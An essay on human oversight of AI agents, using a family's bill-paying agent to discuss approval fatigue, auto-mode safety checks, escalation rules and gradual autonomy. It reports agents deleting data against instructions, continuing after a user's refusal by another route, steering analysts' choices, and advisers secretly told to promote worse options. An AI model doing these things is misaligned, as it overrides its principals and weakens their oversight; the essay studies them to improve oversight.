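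The companies differ more when nobody has set a limit. If Joan had never mentioned the shares, a model that reasons from her intentions might conclude that she would rather sell $300 of them than miss the rent. That could be right, but she may have promised those shares to a grandchild without telling the model. A rule like Microsoft's is easier to test, because an auditor can check whether the agent crossed a stated boundary. But it protects Joan less where she hasn't stated one, so she benefits from writing down her limits whichever model she uses.

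These documents describe how developers want their models to behave, but training doesn't guarantee that behavior. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data had explicit instructions not to run destructive commands. Joan's safest course is to withhold the broker's password, which prevents the sale however the model interprets its rules.

### Whether people have a right to a human decision

Laws like Article 22 are based on the idea that people are owed a human decision. Supporters usually defend this idea by appealing to accountability, explanation or equality. Opponents reply that people are owed a good decision, and that machines may make better ones. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, for instance, has proposed a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human one.

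Suppose, using invented figures, that a benefits office receives 10,000 valid claims. Its staff would wrongly refuse 8% of them, and a machine would wrongly refuse 3%. Half of the refused claimants appeal, and reviewers correct 80% of the mistakes that reach them.

| | Staff decide | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused at first | 800 | 300 |
| Corrected on appeal | 320 | 120 |
| Still wrongly refused | 480 | 180 |

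Insisting on a human decision would leave 300 more people without money they are entitled to, so anyone who defends the right to a human decision has to explain what those people get in return.

**Accountability.** The need for accountability is a good argument for putting someone in charge of an automated system, but a weak one for having a person decide every claim. Someone should have to answer for a wrong decision, and nobody can discipline or vote out a program. But an organization can be accountable for its machine's decisions, as it is for a faulty product, and a named official can be responsible for the system without deciding each case. A clerk who approves whatever the system recommends may even make accountability worse by taking the blame for a design she couldn't change.

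**Explanation.** A person who loses a benefit should learn the real reason, which modern AI systems often can't supply. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that people can require an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data in an automated decision. Courtney Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, doubts that the need for explanation favors human judges. People want an explanation that matches how the decision was really made, and she argues that even honest, careful judges often can't give one because they are sometimes unsure what they ought to do.

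In an invented example, a judge must decide whether a claimant qualifies for a disability benefit. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the narrow reading of the law is right and a 40% chance that the broad reading is. If the narrow reading is right, paying the claimant would be a small wrong, say 1 on a scale of 10. If the broad reading is right, refusing would leave an entitled person destitute, a wrong of 10.

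- **Pay:** 0.6 × 1 = 0.6
- **Refuse:** 0.4 × 10 = 4

The judge reasonably decides to pay. Her written opinion will defend the broad reading, which she thinks is probably mistaken, and is unlikely to mention the calculation behind her decision.

Cox then uses the same uncertainty against the machines' defenders, who assume that people either know what a "better" decision is or can pick a standard and build it in. A designer who picked the likelier reading would produce a machine that refuses the claim every time, regardless of how much worse one mistake is than the other. In the table, "wrongly refused" has a clear meaning only because the example assumes that everyone agrees which claims are valid.

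This objection is convincing for systems with one fixed objective, and Cox says engineers usually have to build systems that way. It is less convincing for an agent based on a language model, which can compare several readings of a rule. Someone would still have to decide how bad each mistake is, much as Joan had to set the range of weights for choosing between care homes. The objection is also weak for claims that depend on a date of birth or a bank balance.

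**Being judged by an equal.** In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that in a democracy, the people who judge should themselves be open to judgment. A juror could one day be a defendant and knows what prison would mean, while a machine has nothing comparable at stake. Unlike the other two arguments, this one would still hold however much the technology improved.

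The argument applies best where the state condemns someone or takes away their liberty. A convicted person may reasonably care who judged her as well as whether the verdict was right. Few people would accept a higher risk of wrongly losing their pension in order to have a fellow citizen calculate it. The argument also assumes that the official and the person affected are in similar positions, which is doubtful when a salaried reviewer at an insurance company refuses an 81-year-old's operation.

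A right to a human decision is therefore easiest to defend for criminal punishment and for cases where people disagree about what the rule should be. For factual questions of eligibility, accuracy matters more, and a chance to intervene may be enough if people can use it. In the benefits example, 150 of the 180 people who were still wrongly refused under the machine never appealed. Some would have been too ill, too busy or too discouraged by the letter to appeal. Joan's own agent could help by noticing a refusal, finding the deadline and drafting an appeal for her to approve.

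The approach in the health insurance laws could protect people who never appeal. If the machine may approve claims but only a person may refuse them, the 300 valid claims that the machine would have refused go to staff. If staff refuse 8% of those, 24 people are wrongly refused before any appeal, compared with 300 when the machine decides alone. This takes staff time, and nobody checks the machine's mistaken approvals. The true number of wrong refusals would probably be higher than 24, because claims that mislead a machine may also be hard for people, and because staff who can see the machine's recommendation may agree with it by default.

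## Making sure the human actually decides

Carol could fall into the same habit as benefits staff who agree with a machine by default. If Joan's agent can't pay a bill until Carol approves it, but Carol taps "approve" forty times a week while cooking dinner, the agent is effectively making the decisions even though Carol formally makes them. A law requiring a person in Carol's role wouldn't change that.

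An approval prompt is a request for a person to allow one proposed action before it runs. Most of the 15 agent systems compared in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) request approval for individual commands or calls to an outside service. Much of the evidence on how well people answer these prompts comes from programmers, who may receive hundreds of them in a session.

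### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes two settings in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In manual mode, the agent stops for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026 and published an experiment supporting the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

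Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

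The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

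In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were safe. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is more revealing. A plan describes the whole job, so users can compare it with what they wanted. Some of those rejections are probably changes of mind, so the figure is better evidence that people engage with plans than that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

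The experiment has several weaknesses. The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, and might have read the prompts more carefully if they had. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers, in which case fatigue explains only part of the fall from 17% to 5%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits when customers let the agent run for longer. It doesn't report how many safe commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked every command would score 100%. Outside tests, some of which Anthropic commissioned, have also found that automated checks stop most harmful actions but miss some.

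The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation. These weaknesses can't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points. But the 13.6% figure shouldn't be applied to Carol, because how much people catch depends heavily on what they are looking at.

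### Prompts that people can read

People did much better in an experiment closer to Joan's household. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a trip budget. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the tasks.

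Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved. The session took about 11 minutes, and people should have refused more than a third of the actions, so they had less time to get bored and more reason to stay alert. Even so, 12 of the 34 people asked to approve or refuse every action let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

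Programmers are often asked to approve agent actions that are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports about agents and files, and finds that human review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 cases, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

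### What a review is worth

The value of reviewing an action is the expected cost of the errors that the review catches, minus the cost of the review:

value = error rate × detection rate × error cost − review cost

Suppose 1% of the agent's larger payments are wrong, each wrong payment costs $2,000, and each review takes $2 worth of Carol's time. The table uses the detection rates from Anthropic's experiment.

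| Reviewer | Detection rate | Savings from caught errors | Value of each review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers on average | 13.6% | $2.72 | $0.72 gain |
| Testers after 50 prompts | 5% | $1.00 | $1.00 loss |
| Automated check | 89% | $17.80 | $15.80 gain |

With these costs, a review pays for itself only if it catches more than 10% of errors. Carol could therefore start the evening doing something useful and end it wasting her time, without noticing the difference. (The last row charges the automated check $2 as well, though it would probably cost less. The formula also leaves out the cost of blocking good payments.)

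The detection rate is easy to confuse with accuracy. If 10 of 1,000 payments are wrong and Carol approves all 1,000, she is right 99% of the time but catches none of the errors. Her overall record would therefore be a poor basis for estimating h, the helper's accuracy in the threshold formula.

Adding a human review after an automated one is worth even less. In the experiment, people caught only 6 of 1,053 dangerous commands that auto mode would have allowed. If 1% of actions are wrong, human review would catch one extra error in about 17,500 reviews. At $2 a review, that error would have to cost about $35,000 to justify the reviews. Checking a transfer of all Joan's $40,000 savings would therefore be worthwhile, but not checking her water bill, unless Carol is a much better reviewer than the people in the experiment.

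This calculation applies only to catching mistakes. Joan should choose her own treatment even if the agent never makes any.

### Why people stop checking

The simplest explanation is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes as people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. An agent that took Carol's forty approvals as evidence that she was happy for it to pay alone could be mistaken, because she may have approved them out of exhaustion.

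Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, is different because it can affect the first prompt of the day. Anchoring makes it worse, since people are more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. If the agent marks a roofer's invoice "verified, recommend payment", Carol starts by assuming it is fine and looks for a reason to object. Without the label, she might first have asked whether the roofer had finished the work.

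Reviewers can also lose their skills, though this happens more slowly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in factories and power plants in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and handle the rest. The operator no longer practices the ordinary work, yet has to take over in the rare cases that need the most skill. Bainbridge concluded that automation can increase the training an operator needs. Carol may know at a glance what a normal winter gas bill looks like this year, but have no idea after three years of approving them.

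Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite research in which people who used automated systems for long periods lost skill, vigilance and the habit of analyzing problems themselves. They also fear a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents will learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. This risk is plausible, but they present it as a possibility, not a measured effect. Some of their evidence comes from essay writing and self-reports, so it doesn't establish how quickly someone in Carol's position would lose her skills.

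*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same agent on the same data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts completed less, but they more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work. The sample is too small to establish whether expertise caused the difference, but the result fits Bainbridge's point that someone who can't do the work will have trouble checking it.

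### How an agent can steer a decision

A person can read everything an agent shows them and still not be the one who decides, because the agent chose what to show. Suppose Carol asks for care homes near her mother. The agent finds thirty and shows her three, leaving out Home B because its website has no booking form. Carol compares the three carefully and picks the best. Everything the agent told her is true, and an approval prompt for the final booking would not reveal that Home B was left out.

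de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, call this selection power: control over which options an agent generates, which of them people see, and how it describes them. They work at the bank Santander and are mainly concerned with regulated finance. Rules that check only the final action miss this kind of influence, because every option on the list may be permissible. They propose generating the options outside the agent and limiting its control over which ones reach the person. Their simulated tests reduced that control without removing it.

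AI agents can steer experts too. In a trial, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, October 2026) asked 50 specialists in cause and effect to analyze a fictional farm cooperative's advisory program with Claude Code, then recommend extending or ending it. The specialists had to make four choices, each with two defensible answers. For example, they could measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). A coin toss decided which answer the agent would favor, and the agent made the best honest case for that answer.

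The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Those coin tosses also predicted 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have predicted 61%. So although the analysts wrote the recommendation, their earlier, smaller choices had largely determined it. More than half of them rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

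Both answers were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake here, and some analysts may have found its arguments convincing. The agent's help also had benefits. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, reports that 55% of analyses had serious flaws without AI and 6% with it. Anthropic ran the trial itself, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The coin toss still makes the main result hard to dismiss, and it also made the agent's influence visible. An ordinary model might lean the same way for every user, and nobody would notice.

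An agent with a bad aim can do more harm. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues secretly instructed some AI advisers to promote a worse option. The 233 participants rated four options before and after taking advice, and one option was designed to be the best. In financial decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, the advice moved preferences toward the worse options by up to 38 percentage points. Between 79% and 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful, so Carol's satisfaction with her agent is not good evidence that it is serving Joan.

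### When a person and an AI do better together

When a person and an AI work on the same problem, the result is often between what each would achieve alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

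In a hypothetical case, Carol might catch 60% of wrong bills by herself, the agent 85%, and the two together 75%. Together they catch more than Carol would alone but fewer than the agent would, perhaps because she sometimes overrules it when it is right. This is a success if the aim is to help Carol, but not if the aim is to catch as many wrong bills as possible.

An earlier review by the same researchers, summarized in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), covered 106 experiments with mostly older kinds of AI. Working with AI helped more when the person started out better than the AI, and often hurt when the AI was better. In the 2026 analysis, results were also better when the person and the AI divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of the task. For Joan's bills, this suggests having the agent compare the meter readings and tariffs while Carol answers questions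 that depend on knowing her mother, such as whether Joan ordered a second phone line.

Feedback may help people learn when to disagree with the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reanalysis of 74 earlier studies, found that explanations from the AI were associated with better joint results when people also learned how their decisions had turned out, and with worse results when they didn't. Carol might learn more from a monthly list of payments that proved wrong than from a paragraph of reasoning attached to every payment.

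All these patterns are tentative. The experiments differed widely, and the reviews can't separate the effect of dividing the work from other features of the studies that divided it. AI agents did most of the 2026 analysis, with small checks by the researchers. The experiments measured performance on tasks with some standard of success, so they can't show whether Joan should defer to an agent about her hip.

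### Automated checks or better conditions for people

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for keeping people in control. It defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risk to people rises as they give up more control, and they find no clear benefit in giving up all of it. They prefer semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control.

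Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. This is a good argument for having people make rare, catastrophic decisions, but those people had evidence from outside the faulty system. Someone approving an agent's command usually has only the agent's own account of it. The example therefore equally supports having human reviewers and giving them independent information.

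Anthropic trusts automation more. It would have an automated check approve or block routine actions, and reports that this let harmful actions through less often than manual review did. It also says the check doesn't eliminate risk, and still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems customers depend on.

Mitchell and colleagues' position is closer to Anthropic's than it looks. Their 2026 paper treats expert attention as scarce and doesn't defend a prompt for every command. Its many remedies include automated checks before human review, clear limits on what an agent may do alone, and reviewing related actions in one batch. They differ from Anthropic in how much support they think the overseer needs. They want developers to give the overseer's attention and skill the same priority as the agent's abilities, and they call for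 regular practice, breaks, and employers who reward careful review.

The hardest question between them is whether people who review rarely will still be able to review well. If Carol gets only two serious decisions a month, she will have more time for each but less practice. Anthropic's advice to review production changes personally assumes that the developer still understands the production system. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorize a sequence of actions as it unfolds. The difference is real, but it doesn't prove that people can't adapt over several years.

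For routine actions, the evidence favors Anthropic, because people miss a lot and get worse as the prompts continue. For the decisions that remain, Mitchell and colleagues are right that a person needs better conditions than a pop-up with two buttons. Their remedies still need testing with agents, because reasonable ideas can fail. Yan let one group of people write standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The rules reduced the number of prompts but left people less protected. The group chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions the agent asked about, while people who had to approve every action let through 40%.

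### Designing a decision for a person to make

Carol should get fewer, larger decisions. Reducing the number isn't enough, since an automated filter in Yan's experiment cut prompts from 18 to 10 and people blocked no more of the excessive actions. Instead of answering forty payment prompts, Carol could approve one list on Sunday, with new payees and unusual amounts at the top. Fixed limits and an automated check would handle the rest.

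Asking for one larger decision can also reveal risks that a person could miss in separate prompts. Suppose the agent may read Joan's medical file and may email her home-help agency. Each action is permitted, but together they could send her diagnosis to strangers. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends showing the combined consequence and tying the approval to the exact action. Carol should see "Send Mom's diagnosis to the agency?" If the recipient or the attachment changes after she agrees, the agent should have to ask again. Someone who approves a plan can also end up with actions they didn't approve, because the agent may not follow the plan. The coding agent Devin stops once for approval of its plan and again when the finished changes are ready.

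Joan also needs real alternatives. For the care home, the agent should start from a list it didn't make, such as the state's register of licensed homes, and report which ones it removed and why. The list should also include staying at home with more help. Before the agent recommends anything, Joan could write down what matters most to her. This helps against anchoring but doesn't fully prevent it. In the farm trial, analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed than when it agreed. The agent should also give the best argument for each home, or make no recommendation. People may dislike this extra effort, which is another reason to keep it for the few decisions that deserve it.

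The time available limits how many decisions Carol can make. If she has half an hour on Sunday and a proper review takes five minutes, she can make six. If the agent sends fifteen, each gets two minutes and she will probably start tapping through them again. The household then has to find her more time, get someone else to help, or narrow what the agent is allowed to do so that fewer decisions arise. Prompts should show whether an action can be undone, as *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests, so that she can spend her time on the ones that can't. The agent also shouldn't wait until an hour before the deposit is due to mention a vacancy at Home B that it has known about for a week.

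Finally, the person must be able to refuse and have the refusal hold. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. If Carol refuses a payment to the roofer, the system should block that payment whether it's by card, bank transfer or check. Refusing should take no more effort than approving, and she shouldn't have to persuade the agent first.

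Carol also needs to know enough to object and have no strong reason not to. She could pay the bills herself one month in every six to stay familiar with them, and an occasional planted error would show whether she is still reading. If she is contributing to the care-home fees, she stands to save money if Joan goes to the cheaper home, so Joan or someone with no money at stake should approve that choice. If Joan refuses the hip replacement, the agent should record her answer and not raise the subject again unless she does or her doctors report something new. If it came back every week with a better argument, she would eventually agree, but it would be hard to call that her decision.

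## Moving the line as circumstances change

The division of decisions that Joan and Carol have agreed on suits an ordinary week, but it will work less well when Joan is in the hospital, Carol is on a flight and the home insurance is about to expire. The household also has to move the line over months, as it learns what the agent does well.

### What should send a decision back to a person

Who should decide on an action often depends more on the circumstances than on what the action is called. Suppose an agent may email documents for Joan. Sending her hip scan report to Carol is routine, but sending it to the neighborhood mailing list, which posts every message on a public website, would publish her medical history. Coding agents have similar rules. According to the AI Agent Index's entry on *Claude Code*, that agent needs permission to read files outside the folder it started in, so whether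 a person must approve reading a file depends on where the file is.

The table gives an example for each of six triggers, with invented limits.

| Trigger | The agent acts alone | The agent asks first |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Pays a $140 electricity bill | Pays a $420 electricity bill |
| Destination | Emails the scan report to Carol | Emails it to the public mailing list |
| Irreversibility | Cancels a physiotherapy session it can rebook this week | Cancels one when the next opening is in three months |
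| Unfamiliar conditions | Orders groceries as usual | Orders groceries while Joan is in the hospital |
| Conflicting instructions | Reorders tablets at the usual dose | Reorders them after a doctor's letter gives a different dose |
| Accumulated small actions | Makes the month's first $15 charity gift | Makes the gift that takes the month's total over $60 |

The amount needs two limits. A fixed limit of $300 would miss a $40 phone bill that jumps to $120, and a limit of 50% above the same month last year would miss a bill that rises a little each year. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes thresholds for escalating to a human based on risk level and amount, but leaves calibrating them to future work, so Carol will have to find her own figures in Joan's bank statements.

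Safin and Balta would have an agent escalate when its confidence is low, when its inputs are ambiguous or contradictory, or when a situation is outside its approved scope. Low confidence is the least dependable of these signals, because agents are often just as confident when they are wrong. Joan and Carol should therefore also have the agent escalate on signs it can observe, such as a supplier it has never paid or a hospital stay in the calendar. Safin and Balta also warn that vague or excessive escalation erodes trust. If a message says only that "something looks unusual", Carol has to investigate it herself.

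Two people can give the agent conflicting instructions. If Carol has told it never to cancel the home help and Joan asks it to cancel Wednesday's visit, the agent should mention Carol's rule to Joan and let Joan decide, since the help is for her. It shouldn't simply obey whoever spoke last. An email asking the agent to "update our bank details" is different, because neither Carol nor Joan wrote it. The agent should treat it as a claim to check, however official it looks.

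A trigger doesn't always have to lead to a question for the user. In Cursor's automatic review mode, fixed permissions and isolated test environments cover many commands, and an AI classifier judges actions that depend on context. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and gives the agent a reason, and the agent can often find a narrower or safer way to continue. Users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats. These are the company's figures for its own product, and a low interruption rate doesn't show that the right actions reached the user. The approach is still useful for Joan, whose agent could send her message to the mailing list without the scan.

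### The household agent's rules

Joan and Carol can write the rules as a short procedure that the agent follows before any action with an outside effect:

1. If the decision is reserved, gather the facts, give them to Joan and stop.
2. If the action would break a fixed limit, or someone has already refused it, don't take it. Tell Carol.
3. If instructions conflict, ask the person whose decision it is.
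4. If the amount, destination or running total is outside the agreed range, or the conditions are unfamiliar, look for a smaller action that stays within the rules. If there isn't one, ask.
5. If the action is hard to undo and isn't on the list of routine exceptions, ask.
6. If the agent is less sure than the threshold for this kind of decision requires, ask.
7. Otherwise act, record the action and add it to the running totals.

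The agent considers its own confidence only at step 6, so being certain about Joan's hip can't get it past step 1. The bank can enforce some of the limits itself, which protects Joan if the agent misreads the rules. After a wait, the agent should repeat the steps before acting, because the bill or the recipient may have changed.

### Electric Elves and the trouble with a single handover

Five of these steps can end with a question or a decision for someone else, who may not answer. Researchers at the University of Southern California ran into this problem in 2000, when they built software assistants for their own office. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the system, called Electric Elves. An agent with adjustable autonomy varies how much it decides for itself and hands control to a person when that seems worthwhile. Each user had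 an agent named Friday that could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a talk and order lunch.

The first version learned from each user's choices when to act and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, and colleagues sat in the meeting room waiting for news that never came. The researchers then added a time-out, so that Friday made the decision itself if the user hadn't replied within five minutes. Performance improved, but there were some dramatic failures:

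- Tambe's Friday canceled a meeting with the division director because it had drawn too broad a rule from past examples.
- Pynadath's Friday wrongly canceled the group's weekly research meeting when the time-out forced it to choose.
- One Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a talk he didn't want to give, after another time-out.

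An agent that waits forever for the user ignores how the delay affects everyone else. A time-out limits the delay, but it gives the decision back to the agent that had just judged the user better placed to make it. The 50 postponements were small actions that added up. Colleagues lost only five minutes to each, but about four hours in total.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a planned sequence. Friday could ask the user, wait, postpone the meeting to allow more time, ask again, and finally decide for itself. It chose a sequence by weighing the likely quality of its own decision against the user's, the chance of a reply by a given time, and the harm that waiting or postponing would do. Users took about five minutes to answer at their desks but about an hour on a handheld device, so no single waiting time would have worked for both.

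The table gives the expected value of four sequences, calculated by the researchers from estimated costs and response times. Higher is better.

| Situation | Act at once | Ask and wait | Ask, then act | Ask, postpone, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
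| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10^17 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The huge negative numbers come from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so only the ranking is informative. Asking and waiting indefinitely is the worst choice in every row. Postponing helps slightly when the user is in the office but hurts when she is away, because she probably won't answer in the extra time either.

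The new version also penalized each further postponement of a meeting more heavily and ruled out a fourth. In seven months the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings, and after the change they never repeated the four failures. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because all ten users belonged to the research group that was testing the system. The agents also changed how some users behaved: they began arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

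A household doesn't need such an elaborate planner. The researchers found that three lines of code closed the selection of the next speaker, a task where conditions hardly varied, at nearly the same time as the full system. Carol can likewise write one fixed sequence for each kind of recurring decision.

### What to do when nobody answers

An agent should stop waiting when further delay is likely to cost more than the person's better judgment is worth. Suppose the agent is 85% likely to be right about a puzzling bill, Carol is 97% likely to be right, and a wrong payment costs $200. Her answer is worth 12% of $200, or $24. If each day's delay adds a $5 late fee:

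- **Carol has a 50% chance of replying each day:** the average wait is two days and costs $10. The agent should wait.
- **Carol has a 10% chance of replying each day:** the average wait is ten days and costs $50. The agent should pay now.

As long as the daily fee and the chance of a reply stay the same, this comparison comes out the same every morning, so having already waited a week is no reason to stop waiting. Scerri and colleagues show this in a more general form. The agent should reconsider when something changes, for example if the supplier sets a disconnection date or Carol boards a long flight.

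Extending a deadline is most useful when a reply is likely but not immediate. An extra day adds little if Carol is about to answer, and it won't help if she will be out of reach for a week.

Joan and Carol should agree beforehand on how each sequence ends, because waiting is safe for some decisions and harmful for others.

| Decision | How to buy time | If there is still no answer |
|---|---|---|
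| Pay an invoice from a new payee | Ask for another week | Leave it unpaid |
| Renew home insurance that expires tonight | Ask the insurer to extend the cover | Renew on the same terms if Joan can cancel later |
| Reorder tablets that run out on Thursday | Ask the pharmacy for a few days' supply | Order the same tablets at the same dose; refer any change to the pharmacist |
| Deal with a water leak while Joan is out | Close the water valve | Call the plumber Carol has chosen, up to $400 |
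| Answer the hospital about the hip operation | Ask it to hold Joan's place | Neither accept nor refuse; keep trying to reach Joan |

Leaving the invoice unpaid risks a late fee, while paying it could send the money to a fraudster. For the insurance, doing nothing is the dangerous choice, because Joan could lose her house in a fire tomorrow. Renewing a policy that she can cancel protects her and leaves the real decision open. When waiting is harmful, the agent should look for a small step like this before considering a larger one. It can also ask someone else. If Carol had a brother, he might know as much about the roof as she does, and a pharmacist knows more about the tablets.

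In the Electric Elves calculations, the best sequences usually ended with the agent deciding, but those calculations included only the quality of a decision and the harm caused by delay, not whose decision it was. Users could account for that by forbidding particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime, and the planner then had to find the best sequence without them. Joan needs a similar ban on the agent deciding about her hip, even though she could lose her place on the waiting list. If she is too ill to answer, the decision passes to Carol and the doctors.

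### Trust or drift

The line can also move over months without anyone deciding to move it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, examined how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions became more common too, from about 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

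Anthropic's explanation is that as people gradually come to trust the agent, they stop approving each step and instead let it work, stepping in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that those users were paying attention. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025 while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, and it makes sense to check an agent less if its work is improving.

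The same figures could describe drift, in which people stop checking because it is tedious. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so some users may have turned the prompts off just to be rid of them. Someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt, so interruptions would then rise even if nobody became more watchful. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. On Anthropic's public API, through which other companies build agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical in longer tasks, which is probably true, but people are still less involved in the harder work.

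The study doesn't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't report how many harmful actions users caught or missed. The most experienced group also isn't typical. The comparison covered people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. People who were unhappy with the agent may have stopped using it before then. Each explanation is probably true of some users, and the same person might trust the agent with good reason on one task and approve its actions out of habit on another.

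It is safer to assume drift in Joan's household, because Carol can't test whether a care home was the right choice the way programmers can test code before they release it. Anthropic notes that people may be slower to shift from approving each action to monitoring in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Now that auto mode is the default on most plans, many new users of Claude Code may never go through the gradual change the study recorded.

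Anthropic also estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions on its API were irreversible. Claude classified the actions from limited context, and almost half of them came from software engineering. The share will probably be higher for an agent that sends letters and pays bills. If Joan's agent takes 300 actions a week, 0.8% would mean two or three questions, which Carol could easily manage. Ten times that share would mean 24, far more than she can review properly in half an hour on Sunday. Step 5 of the household's rules therefore lists routine exceptions, such as confirming an appointment by email.

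### Widening slowly and narrowing at once

To prevent drift, the agent should gain autonomy only when Joan or Carol decides to grant it and writes the change down. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, sets out four levels of autonomy. At the first, the AI helps a person do the work. At the second, the AI does the work and a person reviews all of it. At the third, a person reviews only a sample. At the fourth, the AI works alone within set bounds, with occasional audits.

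Bara recommends at least three work cycles before moving from the first level to the second, five more before the third, and eight more before the fourth. Throughout, the agent must make no critical errors and keep its error rate below a limit. If Joan's utility bills run on a monthly cycle, the agent would need at least 16 months to reach the top level. Bara describes these numbers as reasoned estimates and hasn't yet tested them in the field, so Carol shouldn't treat 16 months as proof that the agent is ready. How much evidence she needs depends on how rare and how serious the errors are.

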